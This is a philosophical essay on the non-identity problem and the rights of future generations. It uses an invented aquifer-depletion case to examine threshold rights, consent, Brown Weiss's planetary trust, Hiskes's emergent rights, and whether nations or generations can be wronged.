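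We cannot avoid the threshold by comparing how people of a given type would fare. Herstein reports an argument from Jeffrey Reiman that we can refer to future people only through their properties, so depleting the earth's resources makes "them" worse off, whoever they turn out to be. On this reasoning, Deplete lowers "the people alive in 200 years" from 80 to 65. But the phrase refers to different people under each policy, so no one's life gets worse, just as a school doesn't make any pupil taller by admitting taller ones the following year.

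Corey Katz argues that Kumar's contractualism cannot by itself solve the problem if wronging someone requires making things worse for her. Someone in the general position of a future citizen has reason to reject a principle that permits Deplete, but the particular woman at 50 would not exist if her country had followed a stricter principle. Kumar has to explain why her general position matters more than this fact about her.

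Herstein himself calls the type-based account appealing but doubts its metaphysics. The account seems to separate an individual from her properties, as if twins who shared every property would still differ in some further respect that made each of them who she was. Many philosophers since Locke have denied that there is any such difference. If they are correct, we can't give a right to someone as an instance of a type without also giving it to that particular individual, and she did not exist when the archer shot the arrow.

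This doubt seems less damaging than Herstein suggests. A particular woman can hold a right *because* she has a property that others share, just as a particular man can owe tax because of his income. Saying this doesn't require separating her from her properties. But a gap in time remains, because the duty exists long before anyone holds the right.

In *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, Campos denies that people who do not yet exist have rights today, because he thinks a claim and its matching duty must exist together. For example, rules about canned baby food may protect babies not yet conceived. The expectation that there will be babies is a good reason for the rules, but Campos denies that it gives anyone a right now. He compares rights without holders to an abandoned theatre ticket for tomorrow night. On his view, rights hold only between people whose lives overlap. Anyone who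 thinks that Beckerman and Pasek's bomber violates his victims' rights will reject this limit.

### Can a right exist if no one could honour it?

Parfit raised a more specific objection with the case of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She gives him a bad start in life, but his life is worth living, and if she had waited several years she would have had a different child. Magnusson, like Woodward and Doran Smolkin before him, thinks that such a child can have a right to be born into minimally decent conditions. Parfit pointed out that the mother could not have fulfilled this boy's right, because only a different child could have had the better start. Campos makes the same point about future people generally. If a person will not be born unless someone violates her right, she exists in no possible world where that right is respected. And if people can have a duty to do only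 what they are able to do, it seems that nobody had a duty to honour it.

Woodward answers that the wrong consists in creating someone whose rights one cannot fulfil, which he likens to making a promise one knows one cannot keep. In Magnusson's example, a man with a heart condition promises to help a friend paint her house, although he knows he can't do physical work. He is not to blame for his condition, and by the day of the painting he can't keep his word, but he still wronged her because he should not have made the promise.

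In Deplete, the country has a duty not to bring it about that someone lives there below 60. It could have fulfilled this duty by choosing Conserve, but the woman at 50 could not both exist and have her right fulfilled. It may sound strange that fulfilling a duty would leave no one to whom the country had owed it, but the same is true of promises. If a man declines to make a promise he can't keep, there is no one to whom he has kept it.

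So the right is intelligible, but the comparison with promising doesn't show that the woman has a *serious* complaint. A false promise usually makes things worse for the person who relies on it. The friend, for example, could have asked someone else to paint. But Deplete did not make things worse for the woman at 50.

### Would people who are glad to be alive waive the right?

Parfit cited a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was 14 when he was born. A politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man wrote that his childhood had been hard but that he now enjoyed his life, and he rejected the suggestion that it would have been better had he never existed. Parfit thought that such a person might waive any right his mother had infringed, which would undermine an objection based on that right.

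Boonin uses consent to defend a version of this argument. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would agree if he could, or will agree when he wakes up. Similarly, the woman at 50 would have agreed to Deplete, or will agree once she exists.

Magnusson rejects both halves of the comparison. The unconscious patient already exists and has an interest in staying alive, so we can ask what he would want at the time of the operation. Before Deplete, there was no woman with any interest in being created. Later agreement doesn't justify the operation either. If the patient wakes up and objects on religious grounds, his objection does not show that the surgeon acted wrongly, as long as the surgeon had good reason to expect consent. Predicting later agreement is also not enough. Members of a cult might brainwash an unconscious man, knowing that he will thank them afterwards,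 but his predictable thanks would not make the brainwashing permissible.

Magnusson also argues that a choice between a bad life and no life is like "your money or your life", so consent would not count. Herstein makes a similar point about waivers under threat. This argument is less convincing. A gunman's threat works because death would be bad for the victim, but Magnusson himself says that never existing deprives no one of anything, so it is hard to see how never existing could be a threat.

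A simpler reply is that a person can be glad something happened without waiving a right against it. Smith is surely glad that he missed his flight, but he can sincerely demand an apology from the airline without wishing he had died in the crash. Likewise, the woman at 50 can be glad to exist and still think her country owed her something better. She could choose to drop her complaint, but her choice would not bind the other 9,999,999 people.

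Parfit gave a further answer to Woodward in *Comments* (1986). In Magnusson's adaptation of Parfit's case, a car crash leaves a man unconscious with his arm trapped, and a surgeon amputates it because he will die otherwise. The surgeon acts against the man's right to control what happens to his body, yet the man seems to have no complaint, since the only alternative was worse for him. If so, showing that Deplete infringed a right is not enough, because the woman at 50 might be in the same position as the patient.

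Magnusson points to two differences. First, if the surgeon had done nothing, the patient would have died, whereas if the planners had chosen Conserve, the woman at 50 would not have lost anything. The surgeon therefore had a strong reason to amputate, based on the patient's own interests. Second, the surgeon did not cause the emergency, whereas the planners who chose Deplete were responsible for the shortage. If the surgeon had deliberately crashed into the man's car to operate on him, the fact that amputation was then the best option would hardly excuse him.

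The first difference is more important, because the second depends on a crash that made the patient worse off, and Deplete lacks that kind of comparison. The first explains why the benefit of existing can't justify infringing the woman's right in the way that saving a life justifies the amputation. Because the amputation is justified, the surgeon infringes a right without violating it. Deplete violates the woman's right unless something else justifies the infringement, such as ending a famine. A somewhat higher standard of living for earlier generations does not seem to be enough.

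### How much do these rights explain?

Suppose all these replies succeed and the woman at 50 has a right against Deplete. In *Human rights, harm, and climate change mitigation*, Berkey is willing to grant complaints of this kind, but he objects that they explain only a small part of our duty to limit climate change.

Berkey argues against the view that emissions are wrong because they will violate future people's human rights. The political philosopher Simon Caney defends a version based on rights to life, health and subsistence. Berkey asks us to imagine that modest cuts in emissions would prevent any further deaths, serious illness or lack of subsistence, but would leave billions of people living barely above subsistence. Larger cuts, at a fairly high cost to people now, would lead to different people being born, who would live as well as we do. Berkey thinks we would clearly have to make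 the larger cuts, but Caney's rights can't explain why.

Raising the threshold to 70 would give people at 65 in the worked example a complaint, but Berkey argues that a higher threshold has unacceptable results when the only alternative is to create nobody. Suppose a couple could have Joe, whose life would be at 65, or have no child. A threshold of 70 implies that having Joe would wrong him. This is very hard to accept, since his life would be well above the decent minimum and the couple could not have given anyone a better one.

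Someone might reply that Joe has a complaint only if the couple could have had a better-off child, Jane, instead. Berkey says that this is an impersonal objection put in the language of rights, rather than a complaint on Joe's behalf, because it depends on what would have happened to Jane.

That is a little too quick, because Smith's complaint against the airline also refers to other people and is still his own. The airline sold tickets to white passengers and refused him. But the airline treated existing people unequally, whereas Jane never existed, so the couple did not favour her over Joe or give her anything he could have had. Unless someone can explain why a merely possible person should affect what Joe is entitled to, Berkey's objection still holds.

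Berkey finds the same problem in Harman's account of harm. Any child Patty has will be deaf, while Tammy can either have a deaf child now or take a modestly burdensome precaution and have a different child who can hear. Harman counts deafness as a harm. She suggests that Patty may be permitted to have a child, but thinks Tammy acts wrongly if she doesn't take the precaution. Yet the two deaf children suffer the same harm. Harman's explanation is that Tammy could have provided similar benefits without the harm, though to a different child. She insists that the harm to the deaf child is still what makes Tammy's choice wrong. Berkey answers that a full explanation of the difference between Tammy and Patty has to mention an alternative that is better, though not for any particular person.

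Berkey's final case, Delayed Climate Change, closely resembles Deplete. High emissions don't affect anyone's quality of life for 200 years. For many centuries after that, people live just above the level where emissions would violate their basic rights, whereas under mitigation different people would have had extremely good lives. Someone who recognises only basic rights must permit the high emissions, and may even have to require them, because cutting emissions would be worse for people alive now, while not cutting them would be worse for nobody.

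Berkey concludes that impersonal reasons must have a prominent role in explaining why we should limit climate change. His case is strong, but it does not show that rights are unnecessary. Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, observe that theories based on how good outcomes are can often explain why such acts are wrong, but cannot easily explain how the acts could wrong their apparent victims. We may need impersonal reasons to explain why a country should choose Conserve, and rights to explain why the woman at 50 in particular has a complaint if it doesn't. Michael Otsuka defends a mixed view of this sort, on which it matters both whether an individual is worse off than she could have been and how good a distribution is, whoever is in it.

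### Lives above the minimum

On a mixed view, people with 65 points of welfare still have no complaint against Deplete. The policy produces 150 million fewer points of welfare than Conserve, but none of the 10 million people alive under it falls below the minimum or is worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The cutoff is also abrupt. If Deplete led to lives at 59, all 10 million people could say that it infringed their rights, but at 61 none of them could, although the gap from Conserve would have shrunk only from 21 points to 19. Some defenders of a threshold soften this by allowing weaker claims of justice above it. Such claims could entitle people at 65 to some help from better-off people, but they do not explain what complaint people at 65 could have against the choice of Deplete, because without that choice they would not have existed.

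According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a view based only on rights to a decent minimum may also provide no reason to prefer a future full of excellent lives to one with no people in it. A country would not infringe these rights by letting a valuable way of life disappear before later people could share it, either. The entry suggests that people today have a duty not to wilfully destroy what they inherited, or the conditions on which other people's long-term projects depend. Later generations would benefit from this duty, but people today owe it to those who passed those goods on and to those now alive who have such projects, so a woman at 65 could not claim anything under it.

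## Can a generation hold emergent rights of its own?

A woman at 65 has no individual claim against Deplete, but she might share in a claim that belongs to her whole generation. In her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued that generations have rights against one another. Anthony D'Amato, also an international lawyer, answered with Parfit's argument when the two debated such claims in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1990.

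D'Amato (1990), in *Do We Owe a Duty to Future Generations*, objected to policies whose only moral justification is that they will benefit future generations. Such a policy changes who is born, so the people its supporters hoped to help never exist. Parfit had large interventions in mind, but D'Amato thought the argument covered every environmental intervention, however small. He relied on chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences can grow very large.

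He allowed that we can reject a policy that is immoral for some other reason, so he was not defending pollution. According to *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* (Brown Weiss, 1990), he also criticised theories of fairness between generations for relying on benefits to humans instead of a moral relationship with nature.

But D'Amato overstated what Parfit had shown when he wrote that a policy of this kind "destroys the very persons you claim to protect". If a country chooses Conserve, the woman at 50 is never born and nobody is killed, so the policy neither benefits nor harms her. Parfit's argument therefore removes one reason for conserving but provides no reason against it. Collins (2007), in *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intergenerational Equity in Global Environmental Governance*, adds that doing nothing also affects who is born, so it has no moral advantage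 over intervening.

Brown Weiss and a third contributor, Lothar Gündling, replied that they were talking about the rights of groups. Brown Weiss held that we can judge whether a policy protects a future generation's interests without knowing how many people that generation will include or who they will be. D'Amato responded in a footnote that left readers to decide whether, if other people replace every member of group A, we can still call it group A and say that we have preserved it.

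### What planetary rights contain

Brown Weiss thinks each generation holds the planet in trust. In law, a trustee looks after property for other people, the beneficiaries. Each generation is a beneficiary of the generations before it and a trustee for the generations after it.

In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, Brown Weiss (2008) supports this idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. A generation must choose rules for using the planet without knowing when in history it will live. She thinks it would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation does, and to be able to use it.

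She derives three principles from this. Each generation should conserve *options*, by keeping natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to pursue their own values. It should conserve *quality*, by leaving the environment no worse on balance than it found it. And it should conserve *access*, so that people in every generation can make fair use of what they inherit. *Planetary rights* are rights to these three things. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, a later restatement, extends the trust to all actions that can affect the planet's sustainability.

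The principles allow a country to use some resources. Collins explains that new technology may provide substitutes, as long as the resource base stays equally diverse overall. She concedes that critics could fairly call "overall" environmental quality too vague to mean anything. Brown Weiss's list of duties includes compensating for environmental damage.

Before a generation is alive, it holds planetary rights only as a group, and a representative has to assert them. Brown Weiss proposed that states should act as guardians for future generations, and that an international commission should monitor how well governments meet their obligations to them. She argued for rights as well as duties because she worried that, with duties alone, people would act from noblesse oblige. If future generations have rights, people today have to consider those generations' interests from those generations' own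 perspective.

This was a proposal for new law. Anstee-Wedderburn's *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* found no binding international agreement that gave future generations enforceable rights as of 2014. However, Nolan's *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (2024) reports a sharp increase in national cases about future generations.

Planetary rights differ from rights to a decent minimum in what they measure. A right to a decent minimum concerns how well a person lives. The planetary right to quality concerns the condition of the planet, compared with its condition when an earlier generation received it. With the minimum at 60, and assuming that nothing else in the environment improves enough to make up for a lost aquifer, the two rights give different results:

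| What people have in 200 years | Right to a decent minimum | Planetary right to quality |
|---|---|---|
| An empty aquifer and lives at 50 | Infringed | Infringed |
| An empty aquifer and lives at 65 | Not infringed | Infringed |
| A full aquifer, but lives at 50 because of bad economic policy | Infringed | Not infringed |

This is an advantage for anyone who thinks that people at 65 have a complaint. The baseline is an aquifer as full as the planners found it, so we do not have to ask what sort of life a particular woman would otherwise have had. But on the interest theory, a right also requires someone or something with an interest that the emptying of the aquifer set back. Brown Weiss proposes that the generation has this interest.

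### Rights as a class or rights as individuals?

Barresi (1997), in *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations*, worried that Brown Weiss's proposal would fail politically. In his view, the Western industrial democracies would have to lead any serious effort to protect future generations, but her theory fitted badly with their legal and cultural traditions. He instead proposed individual rights and duties among people living in the same country at the same time. He thought people would accept these because natural selection has disposed them to care about their own descendants.

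In *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"*, Brown Weiss granted that group rights might be difficult for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but thought that a contract among individuals would not necessarily suit African or Eastern thought. In her view, future generations should have rights "as a class", and the members of a generation also acquire individual rights when it becomes the living generation. She also doubted that biology was a safe foundation, since humans could lose their concern for the future.

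In his rejoinder, *Advocacy, Frame, and the Intergenerational Imperative*, Barresi (1998) found it hard to imagine how humans could lose this concern. He did accept that some countries might prefer group rights, even intergenerational ones. He had in mind clans, tribes and ethnic groups, which people tend to think of as extended families.

This exchange mostly concerned which theory people would accept, not Parfit's problem. Barresi's own scheme resembles Gheaus's argument about parenthood. It could protect the people at 50 through duties that living people owe one another, but it would not give the people at 50 a claim.

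Brown Weiss wants future people to have a complaint against the planners. However, the individual rights they acquire at birth, such as a right to fair access to whatever water is left, are rights against their own contemporaries. Any complaint against the planners, who will be long dead, would have to come from the generation as a group.

Her theory, as Barresi summarises it, also requires each generation to repair any damage that earlier generations failed to prevent. The people at 50 would therefore inherit part of the planners' duty and have to help restore the empty aquifer for their own successors. Wealthier countries would have to help poorer ones do this.

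### Hiskes on emergent rights

The political theorist Richard Hiskes developed a different argument for the same kind of group right. In *The Human Right to a Green Future*, he argues that all present and future people have human rights to clean air, water and soil, which he calls "emergent" rights. In an earlier article, *The Right to a Green Future* (2005), he drew the idea from pragmatist philosophy, which tests ideas by their practical effects.

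Hiskes (2008) begins his argument in *Emergent Human Rights, Identity, Harms, and Duties* with the history of rights. In the seventeenth century, people spoke of "natural" rights, which individuals were supposed to have even without a government. After the Universal Declaration of 1948, people spoke of "human" rights instead. Hiskes takes this change as evidence that our understanding of rights can grow.

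Hiskes thinks environmental rights emerged from the growing connections between people's lives. People have always needed clean water, but technology has made them much more able to affect one another's supply. Many environmental harms now come from the combined actions of millions of people, each of whom may do no noticeable harm alone. He also thinks that people's identities form through their relations with others, so a right that protects human dignity must protect some of those relations. In UConn Today's *Political Theorist Calls for Recognition of Environmental Human Rights*, he describes human rights in general as the product of human relationships.

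Hiskes follows Brown Weiss in treating future generations' environmental rights as group rights, and says it is logically impossible to see them any other way. We can't picture the particular people who will live many generations from now, so he attaches the rights to them "viewed abstractly as members of particular, although abstract, groups".

Even if we have to describe future people in general terms, each of them could still have a type-based right of her own, so it doesn't follow that a group must hold the right.

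Hiskes also responds to an old objection, which he traces to David Hume, that justice requires reciprocity. Future people can't do anything for us, so it seems we can't owe them justice. Hiskes answers with "reflexive reciprocity", the idea that the benefits of respecting future people's rights return to us. People now and people later have the same interests in clean air, water and soil, and he argues that we can't protect these things for ourselves without protecting them for later people, or the other way round. He adds that we make a stronger case for our own environmental rights when we claim them for later generations too.

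Sometimes the interests of present and future people coincide. A factory that stops poisoning a river helps people who drink from it today and people who will drink from it in a century. But in Deplete these interests conflict. People in the first two centuries live better because they are using up the aquifer, and they would get nothing back by leaving it full. Nuclear waste that stays safely buried for 200 years raises the same difficulty. Reflexive reciprocity works best for policies that the present generation already has selfish reasons to adopt.

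Hiskes could still say that we strengthen the case for our own rights by recognising those of future people. That may be a good political reason to recognise future people's rights, whoever those people turn out to be. But it doesn't show that the woman at 50 has lost anything.

### Whose future generations?

Hiskes thinks each society should protect its own future generations first. He hopes this will make environmental rights acceptable everywhere because, as he told UConn Today, every culture has "a vivid sense of its own future generations". The nation is his preferred moral community, the group whose members share an identity and have special duties to one another. He would write environmental rights into every national constitution.

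Migration makes it hard to say who a nation's future generations are. In the United Kingdom, the share of residents born overseas rose from 4.2 per cent in 1951 to 8.3 per cent in 2001. Many of the people who live there in 200 years will have ancestors who live somewhere else today. If Britons should give priority to their own community's future members, it seems they should also care about the present environment of the countries where those ancestors live now. But they can't know which countries these are.

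Hiskes's account of the rights is also in tension with his account of who should protect them. He thinks environmental rights emerged because people became so closely connected, and those connections cross borders. Carbon dioxide from one country warms all the others. If, as Hiskes argues, people are especially responsible for those vulnerable to their actions, their duties to foreigners will often be as strong as their duties to their own successors.

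Hiskes's appeal to identity may not be necessary, because the rights he ends up with are to air, water and soil, which all humans need whatever community they belong to. His remedy also might not work. He wants participatory democracy as well as constitutional protection, but voters tend to give little weight to the distant future, so more participation could lead to less conservation.

These objections count against the claim that a shared identity explains who holds the basic right to clean water and who has the corresponding duty, but not against the right itself.

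### Three meanings of "emergent"

"Emergent" can mean at least three things, and an argument that works for one meaning may not work for another.

A right can be emergent because people have only recently recognised it, which is part of what Hiskes means by the term. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice had the same sense in mind in a 1996 dissent, which Brown Weiss quotes, when he wrote that the rights of future generations were no longer "merely an embryonic right struggling for recognition".

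Collins reports Jörg Tremmel's view that future people have legal rights as soon as a lawmaker codifies those rights. A legislature could entitle everyone born above an empty aquifer to a free supply of water. The woman at 50 could then claim her water without showing that Deplete made her worse off. But people born above an aquifer that had always been empty could claim it too, so the water would not be compensation for Deplete. If the legislature instead promised compensation, it would have to decide what she had lost, and the non-identity problem would return.

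A right can also be emergent because it depends on many people together. Hiskes has this in mind when he says that environmental rights arise from human relations. Joseph Raz's account of collective rights, in *The Morality of Freedom*, makes the idea more precise. For Raz, a collective right exists only if:

1. people's interests justify holding someone else to a duty;
2. these are interests that people have, as members of a group, in a public good, and the right is a right to that good; and
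3. no single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good, such as clean air, is hard to provide for one person without providing it for others. On Raz's account, the interests all belong to individuals, so the group needs none of its own. A reason strong enough to support a duty emerges from those individual interests together.

Suppose that sparing the aquifer would deprive earlier generations of 20 million points of welfare. Raz does not reduce rights to such sums, but numbers make the structure easier to see. One woman at 50 is 10 points below the decent minimum, and a country would hardly have to give up 20 million points for her sake. But 10 million people at 50 are together 100 million points below the minimum, and their combined interest might well justify the duty to spare the aquifer.

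Unlike individual threshold rights, this shows how a very costly duty could rest on fairly small shortfalls. It also makes the cutoff at 60 less abrupt. If Deplete led to lives at 59, the total shortfall would be only 10 million points, which would not justify a sacrifice of 20 million.

But combining people's interests does not create new ones. If Deplete leads to lives at 65, each person's shortfall is zero, so the total for ten million people is also zero. Measuring comparative harm instead doesn't help, because Deplete makes none of these people worse off. Now that they exist, they do have an interest in clean water, and together they might have a collective right that their contemporaries not pollute what remains, but this is different from an interest in Deplete never having happened.

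Finally, a right can be emergent because it begins when its holder comes into existence. The individual rights in Brown Weiss's theory are emergent in this sense because people acquire them when their generation becomes the living one. This fits the usual reply to De George, but that reply addresses only when a future woman has a right. It doesn't address Parfit's problem of how an act could infringe her right if she would not have existed without that act.

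So none of the three meanings solves the problem. A solution would require a generation to be a group in the stronger sense, with its own interests that the choice of policy can damage.

### Is a generation more than everyone alive at a time?

Herstein thinks that generations are not groups of this kind. He takes "generation" to be mostly a way of saying "everyone" who is alive in a certain period, and compares it to the group of people who eat tomatoes. He writes that people "do not group, act, create, identify, or live in generations." Nations, religions and families can give their members a language, a sense of belonging and opportunities they would not have alone, but generations don't seem to provide any of this.

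Some named generations look like exceptions, but Herstein argues that they never included everyone of the right age. The people who lived through the Depression shared an experience that shaped them, and members of the "Free Love Generation" of the 1960s shared music, politics and a way of life. A young person in the 1960s who hated the music and supported the Vietnam War was not a member. The group was important because of its culture, and its members' dates of birth mattered only because they helped determine who took part.

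His test for a real group is whether it can do well or badly in a way that isn't just a description of how its members are doing. His military unit passes this test, but his passengers on the broken-down train do not. If one passenger benefits from the delay while all the others are inconvenienced, we would not say that she also suffered a setback as a member of "the passengers on the train". But if she profited from the destruction of her own community, she might still have lost something as a member of it.

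The same test applies to Deplete. A woman might become rich by selling water during the shortage, so that her life scores 90. She may miss swimming in rivers, but her score already includes that loss. She may feel sorry for her neighbours, but their losses are theirs. Any further loss seems to be one she suffers as a citizen of a damaged country or a member of a damaged culture. It is hard to see what she could have lost just by being alive at the same time as the others.

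A defender of generational rights might say that the shortage itself would unite people. They could come to see themselves as the Shortage Generation, with their own songs, habits and political causes. That would be a real group, but it would not have existed under Conserve, so Deplete could not have made it worse off than it would otherwise have been. The non-identity problem would apply to the group just as it does to the woman at 50.

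### Defining a generation by its members or by its dates

D'Amato's question about group A now leads to a dilemma for anyone who thinks that Deplete wrongs a generation.

We could define a generation by its members. The generation at 50 would then be these 10 million people, and Conserve would have produced a different generation. Deplete therefore did not make the generation at 50 worse off, because without Deplete that generation would never have existed.

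Saying that a generation can survive *some* changes in its membership doesn't help much. On the invented figures used earlier, the two policies share fewer than half of their people by the third generation. If a generation needed, for example, half of its members to stay the same, it could exist under both policies only in the first few decades, and those early generations are the ones that gain under Deplete.

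Alternatively, we could define a generation by its dates, as "whoever is alive in this country in 200 years". This generation exists under both policies, and its average welfare is 30 points lower under Deplete, so it may seem to have lost something.

But a lower average does not mean that any member has lost anything, which was the problem with Reiman's argument. For the loss to belong to the generation, the generation would need an interest of its own, like a military unit's interest in winning. That aim helps to settle what counts as the unit doing well, but a generation has no such aim. If Deplete leads to 20 million people at 50, for example, the generation has a higher total welfare than under Conserve but a lower average, and whether it is doing better depends on which of the two we choose to compare.

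A generation defined by dates therefore exists under both policies, but it has no separate interest that Deplete could damage. We are left comparing two sets of people, which we can already do on an impersonal view without mentioning generations.

### The best reply for Brown Weiss

Brown Weiss could avoid the dilemma by relying on the idea of a trust and dropping the idea that a generation has interests of its own.

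Suppose a grandmother leaves £1 million in trust for "all my grandchildren alive in 2060". The trustee improperly spends £400,000 of it on a cruise for the grandmother's son. On the ship he meets his future wife, and they have a daughter, Mia, who turns out to be the only grandchild. In 2060 she asks the trustee to replace the missing money. The trustee answers that she has lost nothing, because without the cruise she would never have been born.

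This is a poor answer because the trustee had a duty to keep the fund intact for whoever fitted the description, and Mia fits it. She is asking the trustee to put back money that should be in the fund, so she does not have to show that the cruise made her life worse. If the aquifer is like the fund, the people living in 200 years can make the same claim about the water, whether their lives are at 50 or 65.

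The trust argument also avoids Berkey's objection that a threshold of 70 would make it wrong to have Joe, whose life would be at 65. On the trust argument, his parents do not wrong him, because they took nothing they were holding for him. The complaint is about spending the fund, not about creating someone whose life falls below a certain level.

However, Mia's claim depends on her grandmother having owned the money and chosen to leave it to her grandchildren. No one made the aquifer, and no one gave it to the planners on the condition that they pass it on. Brown Weiss needs another reason to think that the aquifer belongs to every generation. Parfit denied that people have rights to a share of particular resources, so he would ask her for one.

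Her thought experiment cannot supply it on its own. She imagines a generation that could live at any time and wants to inherit a healthy planet. This assumes that the rule the generation chose would affect how well off it was, but not whether it existed. If the choosers are particular people, some of them would exist only under a rule that permits depletion, so they would have no reason to reject that rule. If they only stand in for "whoever lives then", they have good reason to prefer 80 to 50. But that is close to saying that the outcome with lives at 80 is better, which someone with an impersonal view could also accept. It doesn't yet show that the people at 50 own a share of the water.

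Some people will find the missing premise plausible anyway. No generation made the earth's natural resources, so it is hard to see why the generations that happen to come first should be entitled to use them up. Anyone who believes that all generations have an equal claim to those resources can use the trust argument and say that the people at 65 have a complaint too.

But the right would then belong to each person as a beneficiary. Mia can sue because she is a grandchild, not because "the grandchildren" have interests of their own. Treating a generation as a group would still be useful. One representative could speak for all the beneficiaries before anyone knew who they were, and a court could order a country to refill an aquifer without dividing the water into 10 million shares. Herstein could accept this, since he thinks "generation" is best understood as shorthand for future people of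 a certain type.

### The best reply for Hiskes

Hiskes avoids the problem differently, because the community he cares most about is a nation rather than a generation. He thinks a nation includes its past, present and future members, so the people alive at any one time are only a stage in its history. Brown Weiss makes a similar point when she notes that groups with cultural rights extend over time, as does Barresi when he suggests clans and tribes.

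This makes D'Amato's question about group A easier to answer. An orchestra can replace all its players over 50 years and still be the same orchestra, because new players join while older ones are still there to teach them. A nation might survive the replacement of its members in the same way. If it would exist under both Conserve and Deplete, choosing Deplete could make the nation itself worse off. The claim would then belong to the nation that existed when its government made that choice, and the people alive at year 50 could share in it only as members of that nation.

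## Can a lasting people be wronged by a choice that changes who its members are?

Deplete could determine who a nation's members are without determining whether the nation exists. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, calls such a choice both a different-people act and a same-group act. He thinks this is the usual case once a nation, people or religion is established.

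### What keeps a people the same?

Deplete can make a nation worse off only if the same nation would exist in 200 years under either policy. "Same" can mean qualitatively identical or numerically identical. Two new coins from one mint are qualitatively identical because they are alike, but they are numerically two coins. An old man is numerically the same person as the boy he once was, though he is very unlike that boy. A nation that suffers a loss has to stay numerically the same while its qualities change for the worse.

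Philosophers disagree about what makes a people numerically the same over time. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, mentions three criteria. Margaret Moore's is a shared political identity, which people have when they take part, or want to take part, in governing themselves together. Anna Stilz's is more institutional, and David Miller's is more cultural.

These criteria can give different answers about Deplete. Suppose that when the aquifer runs dry, the farming towns empty and the national language dies out, but the parliament keeps meeting. On a cultural criterion the nation may have ended, while on an institutional one it is the same nation in a bad condition. If a foreign power abolished the parliament but the language survived, the nation could survive on the cultural criterion and end on the institutional one. Moore would say the people survived the occupation if they still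 shared a political identity and were trying to recover their power to decide together.

Herstein looks for similarities and causal connections between the earlier and later groups, as well as memory and how members and outsiders perceive the group, but he doesn't offer a strict criterion. People therefore partly create their group's identity, though he argues that they can't acquire an old grievance just by telling the right story, because the facts limit which ancestors a group can plausibly claim. *A troubled inheritance* (Garner and Godman, 2024) describes a structural alternative from the political theorist Alasia Nuti, who links people today to those in the past whose social position they would have occupied. That could connect people who share no institutions.

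The nation also has to last long enough for its losses under Deplete to exceed its early gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Deplete improves the nation's own condition by 5 points a year for 200 years and then worsens it by 30 points a year. The early gains total 1,000 points, and the losses exceed them in the 34th year of the shortage. A nation that dissolved in year 220 would have done better under Deplete.

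### When a nation splits or merges

Suppose the nation divides into North and South in year 100. Each seems to continue the old nation equally well, but they can't both be numerically the same group as the old nation, because they are two groups. If the old nation instead merges with a larger neighbour, it is also hard to say whether it survives as part of the new country.

One solution is to let claims pass by inheritance. If a man dies before a debtor repays him, his two daughters can collect the money, although neither is the lender. In *The Temporal Dimension of Justice*, Truccone (2024) considers both collective inheritance and numerical identity when discussing Indigenous peoples who suffered injustices in nineteenth-century Latin America and how such peoples divide and fuse.

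Inheritance works well when the loss comes before the split. If an army seized the nation's land in year 50, the nation had a claim to it, and North and South could each inherit a share. Deplete is a harder case, because by year 100 the old nation has only gained. To inherit a claim, North and South would have to show that the old nation had already lost something while it existed, such as water it had a right to keep.

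### Communities that extend into the future

Even if a nation lasts, it doesn't follow that people today owe anything to its future members. De-Shalit argues in *Why Posterity Matters* that they do, because they belong to a *transgenerational community*, one that persists while its members are replaced. He reasons that if you accept that your community is part of what makes you who you are, and that you have obligations to its other members, you should accept that some of those members have not been born yet.

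De-Shalit supports this with examples of how people behave. Christians baptise their children as earlier Christians did, parliaments open with old ceremonies, and nations mourn soldiers who died before most of the mourners were born. The philosopher Norman Care had objected that we can't have communal ties with future people because we cannot interact with them. De-Shalit answers that people can take a strong interest in others they never meet, and that writers on the environment express guilt about what later people will inherit.

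Most of these ceremonies are about the past, though. A parliament can know which traditions it has received, but not whether anyone will want them in 200 years. De-Shalit also insists that members must be free to criticise their community's values and to leave, which makes the kind of community he describes more attractive but its future less certain.

He accepts that obligations to provide goods weaken for the very remote future, but obligations not to cause enormous harm do not. He thinks people would at least listen if someone told them to share coal with those living six or twelve generations from now. The people at 50 are about seven generations away. *The Community, the Nation, and Obligations to Future Generations* applies the same approach to nations, under the name "thinking like a nation".

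This explains why the planners should care about whoever later joins their community. It doesn't explain what the woman at 50 has lost.

The philosopher Janna Thompson also holds that a political society is intergenerational by nature. As Kwan presents her view, people have *lifetime-transcending interests*, such as a parent's interest in her grandchildren or a scientist's interest in the future of her project. A lasting political society can protect these interests because it can take on an obligation and still exist to meet it after everyone who agreed to it has died. States do this when they repay old bonds.

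Thompson's account is most useful for identifying who might owe something. The planners will be long dead when the woman at 50 is born, but the polity they acted for may still exist. Thompson adds that such a polity can pass its obligations to other groups if it ends, so a split need not cancel them.

### A people as the victim

Page (1999), in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change*, treats the group itself as the victim. He imagines the elders of a Pacific island state meeting near the end of this century. The sea has covered part of the island and the soil has become poor. Most of the population has left for the mainland, where they need another language to earn a living, and many of the old customs have disappeared. Page based the case on the 1995 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose best estimate was that the sea would rise about half a metre by 2100.

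If earlier governments had cut emissions, perhaps none of the islanders alive then would have existed. But the island community would have existed either way, so it can be worse off than it would otherwise have been. Page calls this the *group-centred view*, on which a community deserves respect in its own right. He contrasts it with De-Shalit's view that people should protect their communities because those communities are part of their identity.

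The islanders' community suffers because it loses its language, land and customs, not because its members' welfare falls. Similarly, under Deplete, a drop from 80 to 50 in how well individual lives go isn't automatically a loss to the nation. We would also have to know how the shortage affected the things that make it a nation. If the shortage forced people to abandon their homeland, the nation could have a complaint even if everyone had a welfare level of 65.

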